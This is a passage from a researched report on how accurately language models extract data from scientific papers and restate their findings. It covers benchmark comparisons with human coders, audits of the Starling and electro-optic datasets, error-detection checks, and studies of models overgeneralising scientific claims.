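| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |

These are averages over three sessions. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a background cell counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right, but an outcome cell needed the right numbers. The outcomes were probably also harder to extract. Oami and colleagues point out that papers often spread outcomes over several tables, time points and subgroups, so the model has to find the right number among many similar ones.

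The models could have reproduced some of the data from their training instead of extracting it from the papers. Oami and colleagues therefore compared open-access papers, which developers are more likely to have included in training data, with paywalled ones. They found that accuracy was not consistently higher for the open-access papers.

### Wrong, missing and invented values

Accuracy counts missing and wrong values alike, but only the wrong ones would end up in training pairs. This can make an older model look like a worse source of training data than it is. *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 76.6% for GPT-4o and 94.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 chemistry papers, but most of that gap came from missing values. GPT-4o left out 26% of the numerical values and got 5% wrong, while Gemini left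 out 1% and got 3% wrong. Of the values each model supplied, 6.7% were wrong for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Gemini.

In the first session of the sepsis study, with the standard prompt, missing and incorrect values were far more common than fabricated ones. Reviewers found between 1 and 11 fabricated values per model in the 504 background cells, and 1 or 2 per model in the 208 outcome cells.

Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, give a more detailed breakdown. Their pipeline at the UK Health Security Agency splits papers into pieces, retrieves the pieces most relevant to each question and has Llama 3-70B, an open model from 2024, write the answer. They compared its answers with human ones for 173 fields from 24 papers on measures against COVID-19, and assigned each answer to one of six categories:

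- accurate (42%);
- minor error (28%): a slight misstatement or omission that would not affect the results of the review;
- major error (21%): a serious misrepresentation, such as listing an outcome that the study did not evaluate;
- missing (4.6%): no answer, though usually the paper contains one;
- not stated in the article (3.5%): the paper does not give the information, whether or not the model recognised this;
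- hallucination (1.2%): information from nowhere in the paper.

There were 37 major errors and 2 hallucinations. The reviewers noticed that the model sometimes gave the date a journal received or accepted the manuscript as the study period. It also took interventions and outcomes from passages in the introduction or discussion about the wider field or future work. These are misattributions, since the text is in the paper. Simmons and colleagues rated 68% of the answers as acceptable, meaning that they would accept them from a human reviewer. That standard is reasonable for a first draft that somebody will check, but too lenient for unchecked training pairs.

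Published hallucination rates can also look low because of their denominators. In *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026) describe using GPT-4o in November 2025 to extract details of environmental and wearable sensors from 20 papers. They asked for 38 attributes per sensor, such as the manufacturer, battery type and warranty, and told the model to answer "N/A" if the paper did not give one. They counted a hallucination whenever the model supplied a value that the paper did not report, and divided the count by all 38 attributes. The median rate was 2.63%, or one invented value per sensor.

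But the papers reported only about 8 of the 38 attributes for an average sensor, so the model could invent a value for only about 30, and one in 30 is 3.3%. For training data, the useful denominator is the number of values the model supplied, because an "N/A" would not become a pair. If the model supplied eight reported values and one invented value, 11% would be invented. The totals give a similar result. The model invented 39 values for the 29 sensors it found, and the papers reported 289 values for all 36 sensors, so at least about 12% of the supplied values were not in the papers.

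The empty attributes also raise the accuracy score, because a model that answered "N/A" every time would have agreed with the reference on 79% of the attributes. The hallucination rate leaves out the seven sensors that GPT-4o missed, and Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues accepted a few plausible inferences as correct although the papers did not state them. Some published figures also conflict. For the four sensors in one paper, the reported accuracy is 97%, or one error in 38 attributes, but the reported hallucination rate is 10.53%, or four errors.

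### The effect of prompts and repeated runs

Oami and colleagues tested two common ways of improving a prompt. A chain-of-thought prompt began with "Let's think step by step". A self-reflection prompt had the model look for problems in its first answer and improve it. On background items, neither changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points, and in some cases accuracy fell.

The large exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on outcomes, where self-reflection raised accuracy from 27.8% to 63.0%. In the first session, it cut the number of missing outcome values from 136 to 73, but the number of incorrect ones stayed at 5. In the same session, it increased the number of missing outcome values for the other two models, from 62 to 77 for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 41 for Claude 3 Sonnet. It also increased the time per paper for outcomes from 19 to 53 seconds for Claude and from 46 to 107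 seconds for ChatGPT-4o.

The wording of the question may matter more than such general instructions. Simmons and colleagues wanted the dates of each study, but their prompt asked for its duration and gave "10 weeks" as an example. Only 7 of the 24 answers were accurate, and the mismatch may explain some of the failures. Their prompt about participants told the model to describe relevant subgroups, and the model sometimes inferred subgroups in papers that described none. A generator told to include the dose, age group and duration in every question could make the same kind of mistake when a passage lacks one of them.

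Asking a model for supporting passages has limits too. In January 2024, Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo and Elicit, a research tool built on language models, for *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*. They posed 11 questions about each of 33 papers and required supporting passages. The team found only one passage that was not in the papers. However, the models and the human coders agreed little better than chance on whether a paper contained an answer. The coders found no answer for 26% of the paper-question pairs, while Elicit gave an answer for every pair but one. When asked how a fishing community monitored its waters, for example, Elicit listed interviews, aerial photographs and satellite images, which appear to be the researchers' own methods.

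Asking a model to justify its answer can also change the answer. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama models while developing a tool to detect open-science practices in medical papers, described in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*. They dropped the request because it changed the answers and took more time, but they don't report whether the changed answers were better or worse.

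A model may give different answers to the same prompt. Simmons and colleagues ran their pipeline ten times on 116 fields from 16 papers, with the randomness setting close to zero. On average, the most common answer appeared in 7.1 of the ten runs. The figure was 9.4 for study design, 5.5 for outcomes and 5.2 for interventions. Some answers differed only in wording or format, and the reviewers considered 69% of the variations acceptable.

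In the sepsis study, the three sessions were weeks apart, and the team could not control the model version. The sessions agreed on 76.3% to 91.3% of background cells, depending on the model, but on only 44.8% to 65.6% of outcomes.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. The pipeline described the control groups of two randomised trials identically in all ten runs, but in the accuracy test the reviewers found a minor error in one description and a major error in the other. Merging several runs can also introduce errors. When Spillias and colleagues combined three runs of GPT-4 Turbo, the share of cases in which it missed an answer that the coders had found fell from 21% to 15%, but the share in which it gave an answer where the coders had found none rose from 15% to 19%.

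### Errors in the human reference

All these scores are based on treating the human answers as correct, but people also make mistakes when extracting data. Vinatier and colleagues cite error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person does the extraction. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), the review they cite, gives somewhat more varied figures. One study in the review found rates of 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and the review examined. Another found median rates of about 24% to 26%, with little difference between beginners and experienced reviewers. More than half of those errors were inaccuracies, and the rest were omissions.

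Simsa and colleagues cite a human error rate of about 25% and report 7% to 10% false answers from their models. These rates don't show that the models read papers more accurately than people, because they were measured differently. The human rate comes from trial data and includes omissions, while the models' rate covers items as simple as the title and leaves out "check" answers. A fair comparison would have people and models extract the same items from the same papers.

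The references in these benchmarks should also be better than one person's work, because most come from two or more people with a way to settle disagreements, but they still contain some errors. Simsa and colleagues went back to the papers for 65 cells where most of the models disagreed with the reference. They corrected the reference in 30.8% of these cells and found it valid in 64.6%. In the study by Vinatier and colleagues, pairs of trained students coded 303 articles. An expert later rechecked some of their answers and found errors in 21 of 66 on data sharing, 10 of 60 on reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 on preregistration. Many of the data-sharing errors came from different views of what counted as sharing.

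The fisheries team rechecked 56 model answers that its evaluators had flagged. Of these, 28 were sound, and often more detailed than the human answers. Another 21 were true but too general, and in the remaining 7 the model had clearly misread the question.

These checks focused on doubtful cases, so their error rates do not apply to the references as a whole. Simsa and colleagues corrected about 20 of 774 cells, or 2.6%. Other errors could remain where most models agreed with a wrong reference. But where a model disagreed with both the reference and most other models, the model was probably wrong. Human error therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the 7% to 10% that remained after the corrections.

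The human coders sometimes had more information than the models. In the psychology benchmark, they could consult supplementary files and follow citations, while the models had only the paper. Vinatier and colleagues found that their tool missed almost every ORCID (a researcher's identification number), probably because journals often put it behind an icon that the parser did not read. That would be an error in the parser rather than the model, but a fine-tuning pipeline with the same parser would lose the same information.

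### The items that fail most often

Across these studies, models most often fail when a paper contains several plausible answers, or when the answer is scattered or requires judgement. Such items include results at particular time points, the size of a particular group, complete lists of interventions or software, and assessments of a study's methods. Models do best on facts that a paper states once and clearly, such as the title, year and study design. People have trouble with similar items. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013) cites earlier work in which people made the most errors when extracting outcomes, with error rates as high as 77%.

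Newer studies mostly fit this pattern. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026), two modes of GPT-5 came close to human coders on explicit items such as age and total sample size, but diverged from them on quantitative results and details of method. One mode also duplicated sample sizes and inferred illnesses that participants had alongside depression. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a health economics study, costs had the highest rate of incorrect values (25.37%). But outcomes were not always harder to extract, since accuracy was higher for healthcare use (84.18%) than for study characteristics (62.75%).

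An overall accuracy of around 90% is therefore a poor measure of a training set's quality. The average includes titles and dates, which few developers would write training pairs about. Most pairs concern results and the conditions under which they hold. The same caution applies to an early and often cited result from Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023). In *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*, they obtained 96.3% accuracy with Claude 2 on 160 data elements from clinical trials.

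The most recent models in these benchmarks date from early 2026, and newer ones are now in use. Vinatier and colleagues tested Llama models from 2024 but edited their article with Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The chemistry results suggest that newer models will leave fewer blanks and make fewer mistakes with numbers. How much they will improve on the hardest items is less certain, because a better model can't determine which of two sample sizes a vague question refers to, or what counts as sharing data.

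## Audits of large datasets built from papers

The comparisons with human coders covered a few hundred papers at most, and they measured raw output. Two projects from 2026 built datasets from the literature, filtered them, and then measured the errors in the records they kept. Starling, from the University of Pennsylvania, has about 6.3 million biomedical records. A laboratory at the New Jersey Institute of Technology built a far smaller database of the electro-optic properties of crystals.

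Both projects produce structured records rather than training pairs. Each record is a row with separate fields, such as a drug, a result and whether the patients had eaten. A developer can write training pairs from these rows, but any errors in the rows carry over into the pairs.

### How Starling makes its records

*Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that starts from a one-sentence request, such as finding all molecules with reported oral bioavailability. The corpus has 22.5 million PubMed papers and about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is too much to read in full for each request, so a small model tagged each paragraph in advance with the molecules, genes, diseases and other entities it mentions. For each request, GPT-5.4 writes search filters, such as one that keeps only passages mentioning both a small molecule and the blood-brain barrier. Another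 model checks samples of the passages the filters keep and exclude, and GPT-5.4 revises the filters until it estimates that 80% of the kept passages are relevant.

GPT-5.4 also designs the form, except for chemical reactions, where the team wrote it by hand. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, then reads the selected papers only a few paragraphs at a time and fills in one or more records, each with a supporting passage. It cannot read figures. The first pass produces many poor records, and Jones and colleagues warn that using Starling without a judge could create a large amount of low-quality data.

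Their judge is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that learned from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 graded 5,000 extractions for each of six tasks, and the team trained the small model to reproduce those verdicts, holding back 1,000 per task for testing. The judge keeps a record only if it passes on all five axes:

- task relevance: the record is the kind of data the request asks for;
- primary label: the main result matches the source;
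- supporting passage: the passage is faithful to the paper and contains the claim;
- entity: the claim is about the molecule, gene or protein named in the record;
- accuracy: the other fields match the passage.

The detailed rubric has looser wording for the last axis. The criteria are whether the core claim is faithful to the source and whether anything in the record contradicts the paper or is made up. A record that leaves out whether the patients had eaten could therefore pass, because the omission doesn't contradict the paper.

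The whole process costs about a tenth of a cent per record, plus about $400 to train the judge. Wen and colleagues paid $5 to have a person check one example.

### What two frontier models rejected

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each examined at least 3,000 records that passed filtering for each task. The table gives the share of these records that failed on at least one axis.

| Task | Records kept | Failed, by Opus 4.7 | Failed, by GPT-5.4 |
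|---|---|---|---|
| Oral bioavailability (how much of a swallowed drug reaches the blood) | 163,000 | 0.56% | 5.06% |
| Links between genes and diseases | 3.0 million | 0.88% | 5.70% |
| Location of proteins in the cell | 1.8 million | 1.12% | 5.56% |
| Lethal dose (LD50, the dose that kills half the animals) | 91,000 | 3.89% | 5.72% |
| Crossing the blood-brain barrier | 304,000 | 4.05% | 5.88% |
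| Chemical reactions | 916,000 | 4.68% | 7.78% |

Weighted by dataset size, Opus 4.7 would reject about 1.7% of all records (roughly 110,000) and GPT-5.4 about 6% (roughly 370,000). In their introduction, Jones and colleagues give only the lower range of error rates, 0.6% to 4.7%, although their abstract covers both judges.

The gap for oral bioavailability is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is less than one percentage point with 3,000 records and a failure rate of 5%. The judges may disagree about which claims are fair inferences and which are unsupported, but there is no breakdown by axis that would confirm this.

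GPT-5.4's rejection rate is also hard to interpret because the filter is a small model trained to copy GPT-5.4's judgments. The filter should already have removed most of the records that GPT-5.4 would reject, so the 5% to 8% that GPT-5.4 still rejects may largely measure how often the filter fails to copy it. The filter has probably also learned to miss the errors that GPT-5.4 misses. Opus 4.7 had no part in the training and is a more independent check, but it may simply be more lenient. The published results also don't show whether the two models rejected the same records, so the share of reactions rejected by at least one of them could be from 7.8% to 12.5%.

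Six annotators reviewed records on the blood-brain barrier and lethal doses to test whether a model judge's verdicts could replace a person's. For each task, all six reviewed the same 20 records and each reviewed five more, for a total of 50 different records. On the shared records, the judge's verdicts matched the annotators' 95.8% of the time for the blood-brain barrier and 92.0% for lethal doses. The annotators agreed with each other slightly less often, 95.1% and 90.6% of the time.

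Jones and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. But the annotators passed 97.3% of the records for the blood-brain barrier and 94.0% for lethal doses, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often. Too few records failed for the comparison to show whether the judge can identify incorrect records. It does suggest that the failure rate for these two tasks is below 10%. The annotators did not review the other four tasks, which include the largest dataset and the one with the highest failure rates.

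### Errors in databases that people curated

Jones and colleagues also used Starling's records to find errors in four hand-curated databases. They took the molecules with at least three Starling records and looked for cases where most of those records disagreed with the database. Annotators then read the supporting documents for 8,765 extractions and decided whether Starling or the database was wrong, or whether the literature was ambiguous.

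| Database | Property | Database wrong | Starling's majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3DB | Blood-brain barrier | 19.7% | 1.8% |
| BBB_Martins | Blood-brain barrier | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| Bioavailability_Ma | Oral bioavailability | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| LD50_Zhu | Lethal dose | 5.5% | 1.5% |

Some of the database errors are obvious. BBB_Martins lists thiopental, an anaesthetic that works by acting on the brain, as unable to cross the blood-brain barrier. It gives the same label to levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, although 91% of Starling's 2,503 records on levodopa list it as able to cross.

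The comparison is weaker evidence that Starling's individual records are more accurate than the databases. Its percentages are based on the majority view among at least three records, which cancels out many isolated mistakes. If each record had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least two out of three would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if a developer wrote a training pair from each record, about 5% of the pairs would be based on a wrong record.

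The annotators also checked only disagreements, so they would have missed any molecule where Starling and the database made the same mistake. They judged each case from documents that Starling had found. The error rates for both are therefore minimums, and they apply only to molecules with several published reports.

### The electro-optic database

The Pockels coefficient measures how much a voltage changes the way an electro-optic crystal bends light. The effect depends on direction, so one crystal has several coefficients, distinguished by subscripts, as in r₃₃ and r₁₃. Each coefficient also has one value when the crystal is free to deform and another when it is clamped. These values vary with temperature and strain, so a number without all this information is of little use.

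*From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (Datta, 2026) describes how the laboratory collected these values. In September 2026, the laboratory processed 49 papers with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and simple software for reading certain tables, producing 816 candidate values, including some for related properties such as stiffness. A filter with fixed rules accepted a value only if it had a recognised label, a suitable unit and a plausible size, and the number appeared exactly in the source. The filter also held back values that a paper had quoted from earlier work.

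The gate accepted 414 values, held 215 for review and rejected 187. Of the 402 values held or rejected, 137 concerned properties that the database doesn't cover and others may have been correct values with unusual labels, so not all were errors. The most common reason for stopping a value was a corrupted, missing or unrecognised label, which affected 195 values. Another 86 came from other papers. Manoj and colleagues analysed the same run and found no confirmed case of an invented value.

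Manoj and colleagues then compared the 112 values that the gate had accepted from three papers with reference values that people had collected from the same papers. Only 64 matched in every field. They showed that 30 (27%) were defective, and could neither confirm nor disprove the remaining 18. The three papers are older and packed with tables, and one is a scan, so the team calls this a stress test and expects fewer defects in a typical modern paper.

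Datta reports a broader test on 303 values read by hand from 16 papers. With every field required to match, precision was 0.51 and recall 0.48. About half of the pipeline's output differed from the human reading in at least one field, and the pipeline failed to reproduce about half of the values in that reading. These papers weren't a random sample either, because the laboratory chose them to cover the range of extraction difficulties, including papers with many numbers that could be mistaken for coefficients.

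### Right numbers in the wrong slots

Many of the failures were labeling errors. On an earlier run, 74% of the numbers were correct when the test ignored their labels. Nearly half of the values that failed the full test were correct numbers stored under the wrong label, such as a value for r₁₃ stored as r₃₃, or a value for a clamped crystal stored as one for a free crystal. Of the 30 defective values in the three-paper audit, 11 had the right number but the wrong coefficient label, and another two had the wrong clamping condition.

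This is misattribution within the paper, which the gate's search for the number in the source could not catch.

Two attempts to improve the extraction had mixed or bad results. When Datta added a step that also gave the model images of the pages, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43, but precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38 because the model produced extra values from figures that contained no coefficient. A prompt change meant to better record whether a value was measured or calculated drastically reduced recall.

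### Checks by physical law and by agreement

A check based on physical law can detect a wrong slot without reference data. In crystals with the structure of indium phosphide, symmetry allows only one independent Pockels coefficient, r₄₁. When the pipeline extracted r₁₁, r₁₃, r₂₂ and r₃₃ for indium phosphide, the gate could therefore reject all four. The rule rejected 20 values in the run, but the laboratory had written it for only one class of crystal.

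To test more rules of this kind, Manoj and colleagues applied symmetry rules to every crystal class and added checks for malformed labels, implausible stiffness and records that contradicted themselves or each other. Together, the rules and checks flagged 29 of the 112 accepted values, including 21 of the 30 defective ones. Removing everything flagged would have left 83 values, of which at least nine, or 11%, were defective. Most of those nine were correct numbers with wrong labels that the crystal's symmetry allows, so no symmetry rule can catch them.

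Equations that connect several properties can go further. One of them states that a crystal's piezoelectric stress coefficient equals twice its strain coefficient times its stiffness. For one crystal the extracted stress coefficient was 5.16 C/m² and the stiffness 25 GPa, which implies a strain coefficient of about 103 pm/V. The database had 10.73, almost exactly a tenth of that, so the check found a unit error and suggested the correction. When the team inserted ten single errors into two complete sets of published constants, equations like this caught eight. They missed a 10% slip and a number taken from the neighbouring table cell. (The blood-pressure passage allows a similar check, since the difference from placebo must equal 6 minus 2.)

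Agreement between papers is the other main check. If several papers report the same quantity, a wrong value should be far from the rest. The team works with y, the base-10 logarithm of each value, so that an error by a factor of ten becomes a shift of 1. The score is

z = 0.6745 (y − ỹ) / MAD

where ỹ is the median of the group and MAD is the median distance from it. In the simulation described below, the check flags a value if z is above 3.5 or below −3.5, and it never uses a MAD smaller than 0.03. Suppose five papers give 30, 31, 32, 33 and 310 pm/V. The last value is 0.99 above the median on the logarithmic scale, which gives a z of about 22. It is also very close to ten times the median, so a lost decimal point is likely and the software can propose 31 as a repair.

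This check needs at least three reports, and it fails if later papers copied a wrong value from an earlier one. It can also flag a correct measurement made under unusual conditions. Datta's pipeline therefore keeps outliers but gives them little weight in training.

### The simulated test

Nobody knows every error in a real collection of papers, so Manoj and colleagues also simulated a collection. They invented 400 materials with known true values and about 1,300 reports of them, then made 15% of the reports wrong using seven kinds of error, including unit errors, misread digits, values from another material and fabricated values. They repeated the simulation ten times. The detector combined a check for values of impossible size, an equation connecting three quantities, agreement between reports, and a model that predicted each value from similar materials.

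Together these checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong. Removing every flagged value would cut the error rate from 15% to about 3.3%, but would also remove about 2.5% of the correct values. The values flagged by the equation were almost always wrong, but it could be applied to only some of the reports and found a third of all errors. Checking whether reports agreed found 58%. The model found 72% but raised more false alarms.

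Plausible errors were the hardest to detect. The combined checks found every unit error but only 68% of invented values, 57% of misread digits and 55% of values that belonged to another material. Precision also depends on how common errors are. When only 5% of the reports were wrong, 55% of the flagged values were errors.

The team chose the mix of errors and made the invented property fairly easy to predict, which helps the model-based check. They say the percentages are not predictions for a real database. The results of the real audit were less encouraging. The checks found 21 of 30 defects, and 11% of the remaining values were still defective.

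The simulation also shows that errors in test data can hide some of the benefit of cleaning. Cleaning the training data reduced a predictor's average error by 22% when measured against the true values, but the reduction appeared to be only 16% when measured against uncleaned test data. Test errors may also have hidden some of the benefit of Starling's records, which were added to the training data of a model that predicts whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a molecule that crosses above one that doesn't. Adding the records raised this score from 0.768 to 0.890 on a test made from the literature, but on the test set from BBB_Martins it fell from 0.916 to 0.909. BBB_Martins wrongly labels levodopa as not crossing the barrier, so a correct prediction for that molecule is scored as an error.

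### Why a search for the best material finds the errors

Researchers often build such databases to find the material with the largest value of some property, which favours errors. Suppose 1,000 materials have true coefficients between 10 and 100 pm/V, and a unit error multiplies 20 of them by ten. Those 20 now have recorded values between 100 and 1,000 pm/V and fill the top twenty places, although they make up only 2% of the data.

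When 15% of the reports in the simulation were wrong, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors. Cleaning reduced that share to 1%. With only 5% of the reports wrong, the share before cleaning was still 39%. A real example is the cadmium telluride value of 110 pm/V, which was the label of a crystal direction. The same paper gives the coefficient as 15.5 pm/V, so the mistake made the crystal look seven times as responsive as it is.

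The same selection can occur in fine-tuning data. If a developer writes question-answer pairs about which material has the highest coefficient, or which treatment had the largest effect, the answers will have a higher error rate than a random sample of the same records.

### Correct values without their conditions

Records in a dataset can also conflict when every number is right. Of the 232 Pockels and related coefficients that the gate accepted, at least 39% had what Manoj and colleagues call a look-alike, a record with the same material, coefficient, paper and recorded conditions but a value more than 10% different. The detail missing from the records was often the crystal's phase or an applied field. Memory pairs written from two such records would have the same prompt but different completions, and checking the numbers would not fix this.

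Starling's records vary in a similar way. For a third of the molecules with more than five records on the blood-brain barrier or lethal doses, at least two different outcomes each appear in 20% or more of the records. But Starling also stores many of the conditions that could explain these differences. For lethal doses, the route of administration accounts for an average of 56% of the variation among a molecule's records. Including the route in the prompt of a fine-tuning pair therefore avoids much of the contradiction, while omitting it makes the answer misleading even when the record is faithful to the paper.

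### Why the two error rates are so far apart

Much of the difference between a few per cent in Starling and about half in the electro-optic database probably comes from the difficulty of the task. A paper can state in one sentence that a drug crosses the blood-brain barrier, while a Pockels coefficient may be one of dozens of similar numbers in a table, with its direction in a subscript and its conditions in a caption. Within Starling, chemical reactions had 12 fields to fill and the highest failure rate with both judges, which supports this explanation.

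The models and filters also differ. Gemma 4 31B is newer than GPT-4o, and Starling's filter learned from a frontier model, while the electro-optic gate used fixed rules. But in the earlier extraction study, only 6.7% of the values GPT-4o supplied for the chemistry papers were wrong, so its age alone is unlikely to explain a mismatch in half the values.

The audits would also have produced different rates from the same data because their methods differed. For the electro-optic database, people read the papers independently and then compared the results. For Starling, a model was given a finished record and its supporting passage and looked for faults. If the passage was misleading without the rest of the paper, or if the software had misread a digit in the PDF, the model might have been unable to tell. Only the electro-optic audit measured how many values the pipeline had missed.

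The audits also differ in what they count as an error, which affects their scores. A Starling record can pass with some details missing, while an electro-optic value had to match on the number, material, coefficient, clamping condition and type of contribution. If each of those five fields were right 87% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right about half the time. When Datta merged labels that crystal symmetry makes equal, recall on the electro-optic values rose from 0.593 to 0.658.

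No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The electro-optic results also come from one laboratory and concern one unusually difficult property. Starling's rates are probably the better guide for pairs about a simple finding on a named drug or gene, but they are likely to be too optimistic for pairs that give a number with several conditions attached.

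## Claims made broader than the study supports

The numbers in a training pair can all be correct while its claims are broader than the study supports. Most of the evidence on how often models overgeneralize comes from summaries rather than training pairs, but the tasks are similar because in both a model reads a text and restates its findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from.

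### Three changes in wording

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes that make a conclusion sound more general. The table gives a slightly shortened example of each.

| Change | In the abstract | In the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified or limited claim to a generic one | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing these clots after such operations. (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
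| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats. (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| From description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention. | Patients with established cardiovascular disease should consider the diet as a preferred approach. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

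A generic claim describes a whole category without a quantity. "Children like sweets", for example, could mean some, most or all children. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised 200 abstracts, the most common change was the introduction of a generic claim, which occurred in 51 summaries. The past tense became the present in 41, and a description became a recommendation in only 5.

The test compares wording and does not check whether the broader claim is true. It is also stricter than the definition of overgeneralisation used for the blood-pressure trial. "The drug lowers systolic pressure in adults over 65 who take a diuretic" covers only the kind of people the trial enrolled, but Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as an overgeneralisation because it is in the present tense.

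### How often the models broadened a conclusion

Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Peters and Chin-Yee collected the first summaries from January 2024 and tested the newer models in March 2025. Two researchers coded every text for broad wording. A third coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and got similar results.

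The comparison is clearest for the medical abstracts, because only 20 of the 100 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
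| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They got these figures by subtracting the 20 abstracts that already had broad conclusions from each total of broad summaries. Those 20 could not count as new overgeneralisations, so the rate among the other 80 abstracts was higher. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 73 of the 80, or 91%. However, a summary counted if it had even one broad conclusion, so the rate per claim was probably lower.

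The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did best. Their differences from the abstracts were small enough to be due to chance, but they may still have broadened some claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, though Peters and Chin-Yee tested it on too few texts to rule out chance.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 model summaries of full medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for clinicians. The odds ratio for a broad conclusion in the model summaries was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If 40 in 100 human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 in 100 model summaries had one, which is less than twice as many. Press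 officers, who have more reason to promote a result, might also write broad conclusions more often than the experts.

The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may backfire, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

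### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten of these, and no later study repeats the full test. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalisations did not reliably appear, but this test covered only one article.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep the degree of certainty in a scientific finding or change it, for example from "may cause" to "causes". When asked to rewrite findings as newspaper reports, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 of 55.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash of 69.5%. Gemini mostly raised it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. Paraphrasing is closer to writing a training pair than news writing is, and news writing invites stronger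 language. Five smaller models asked only to paraphrase findings still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them.

Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect of temperature. The models they tested distorted certainty more often at a temperature of 0, mainly by making claims sound more certain. Certainty and scope are different measures, but a developer can't assume that a temperature of 0 makes a generator more cautious.

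Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of changed paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from raising it more often than they lowered it. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the average looked fine even though four in ten paraphrases were still wrong.

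*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) covers the newest models, in systems that search the web and write reports from many documents. A judge scored each main conclusion from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the evidence in the cited documents, where 3 or more meant materially misleading. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the "materially misleading" verdicts in a sample.

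Some of the faulty claims presented a result from one experimental setting as a general rule. One report stated that models based on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The cited evidence supported these advantages only in particular comparisons, and sometimes showed the reverse.

These systems opened few of the documents they cited, 19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave them the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share nearly as much.

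A generator given only an abstract or a results section can miss the limits of a finding in the same way. It is therefore a sensible precaution to send each result with the relevant methods and limitations, and to include a specific instruction about scope. The results from multi-document reports don't show how much this would help with pairs from a single paper.

### Using a model to judge scope

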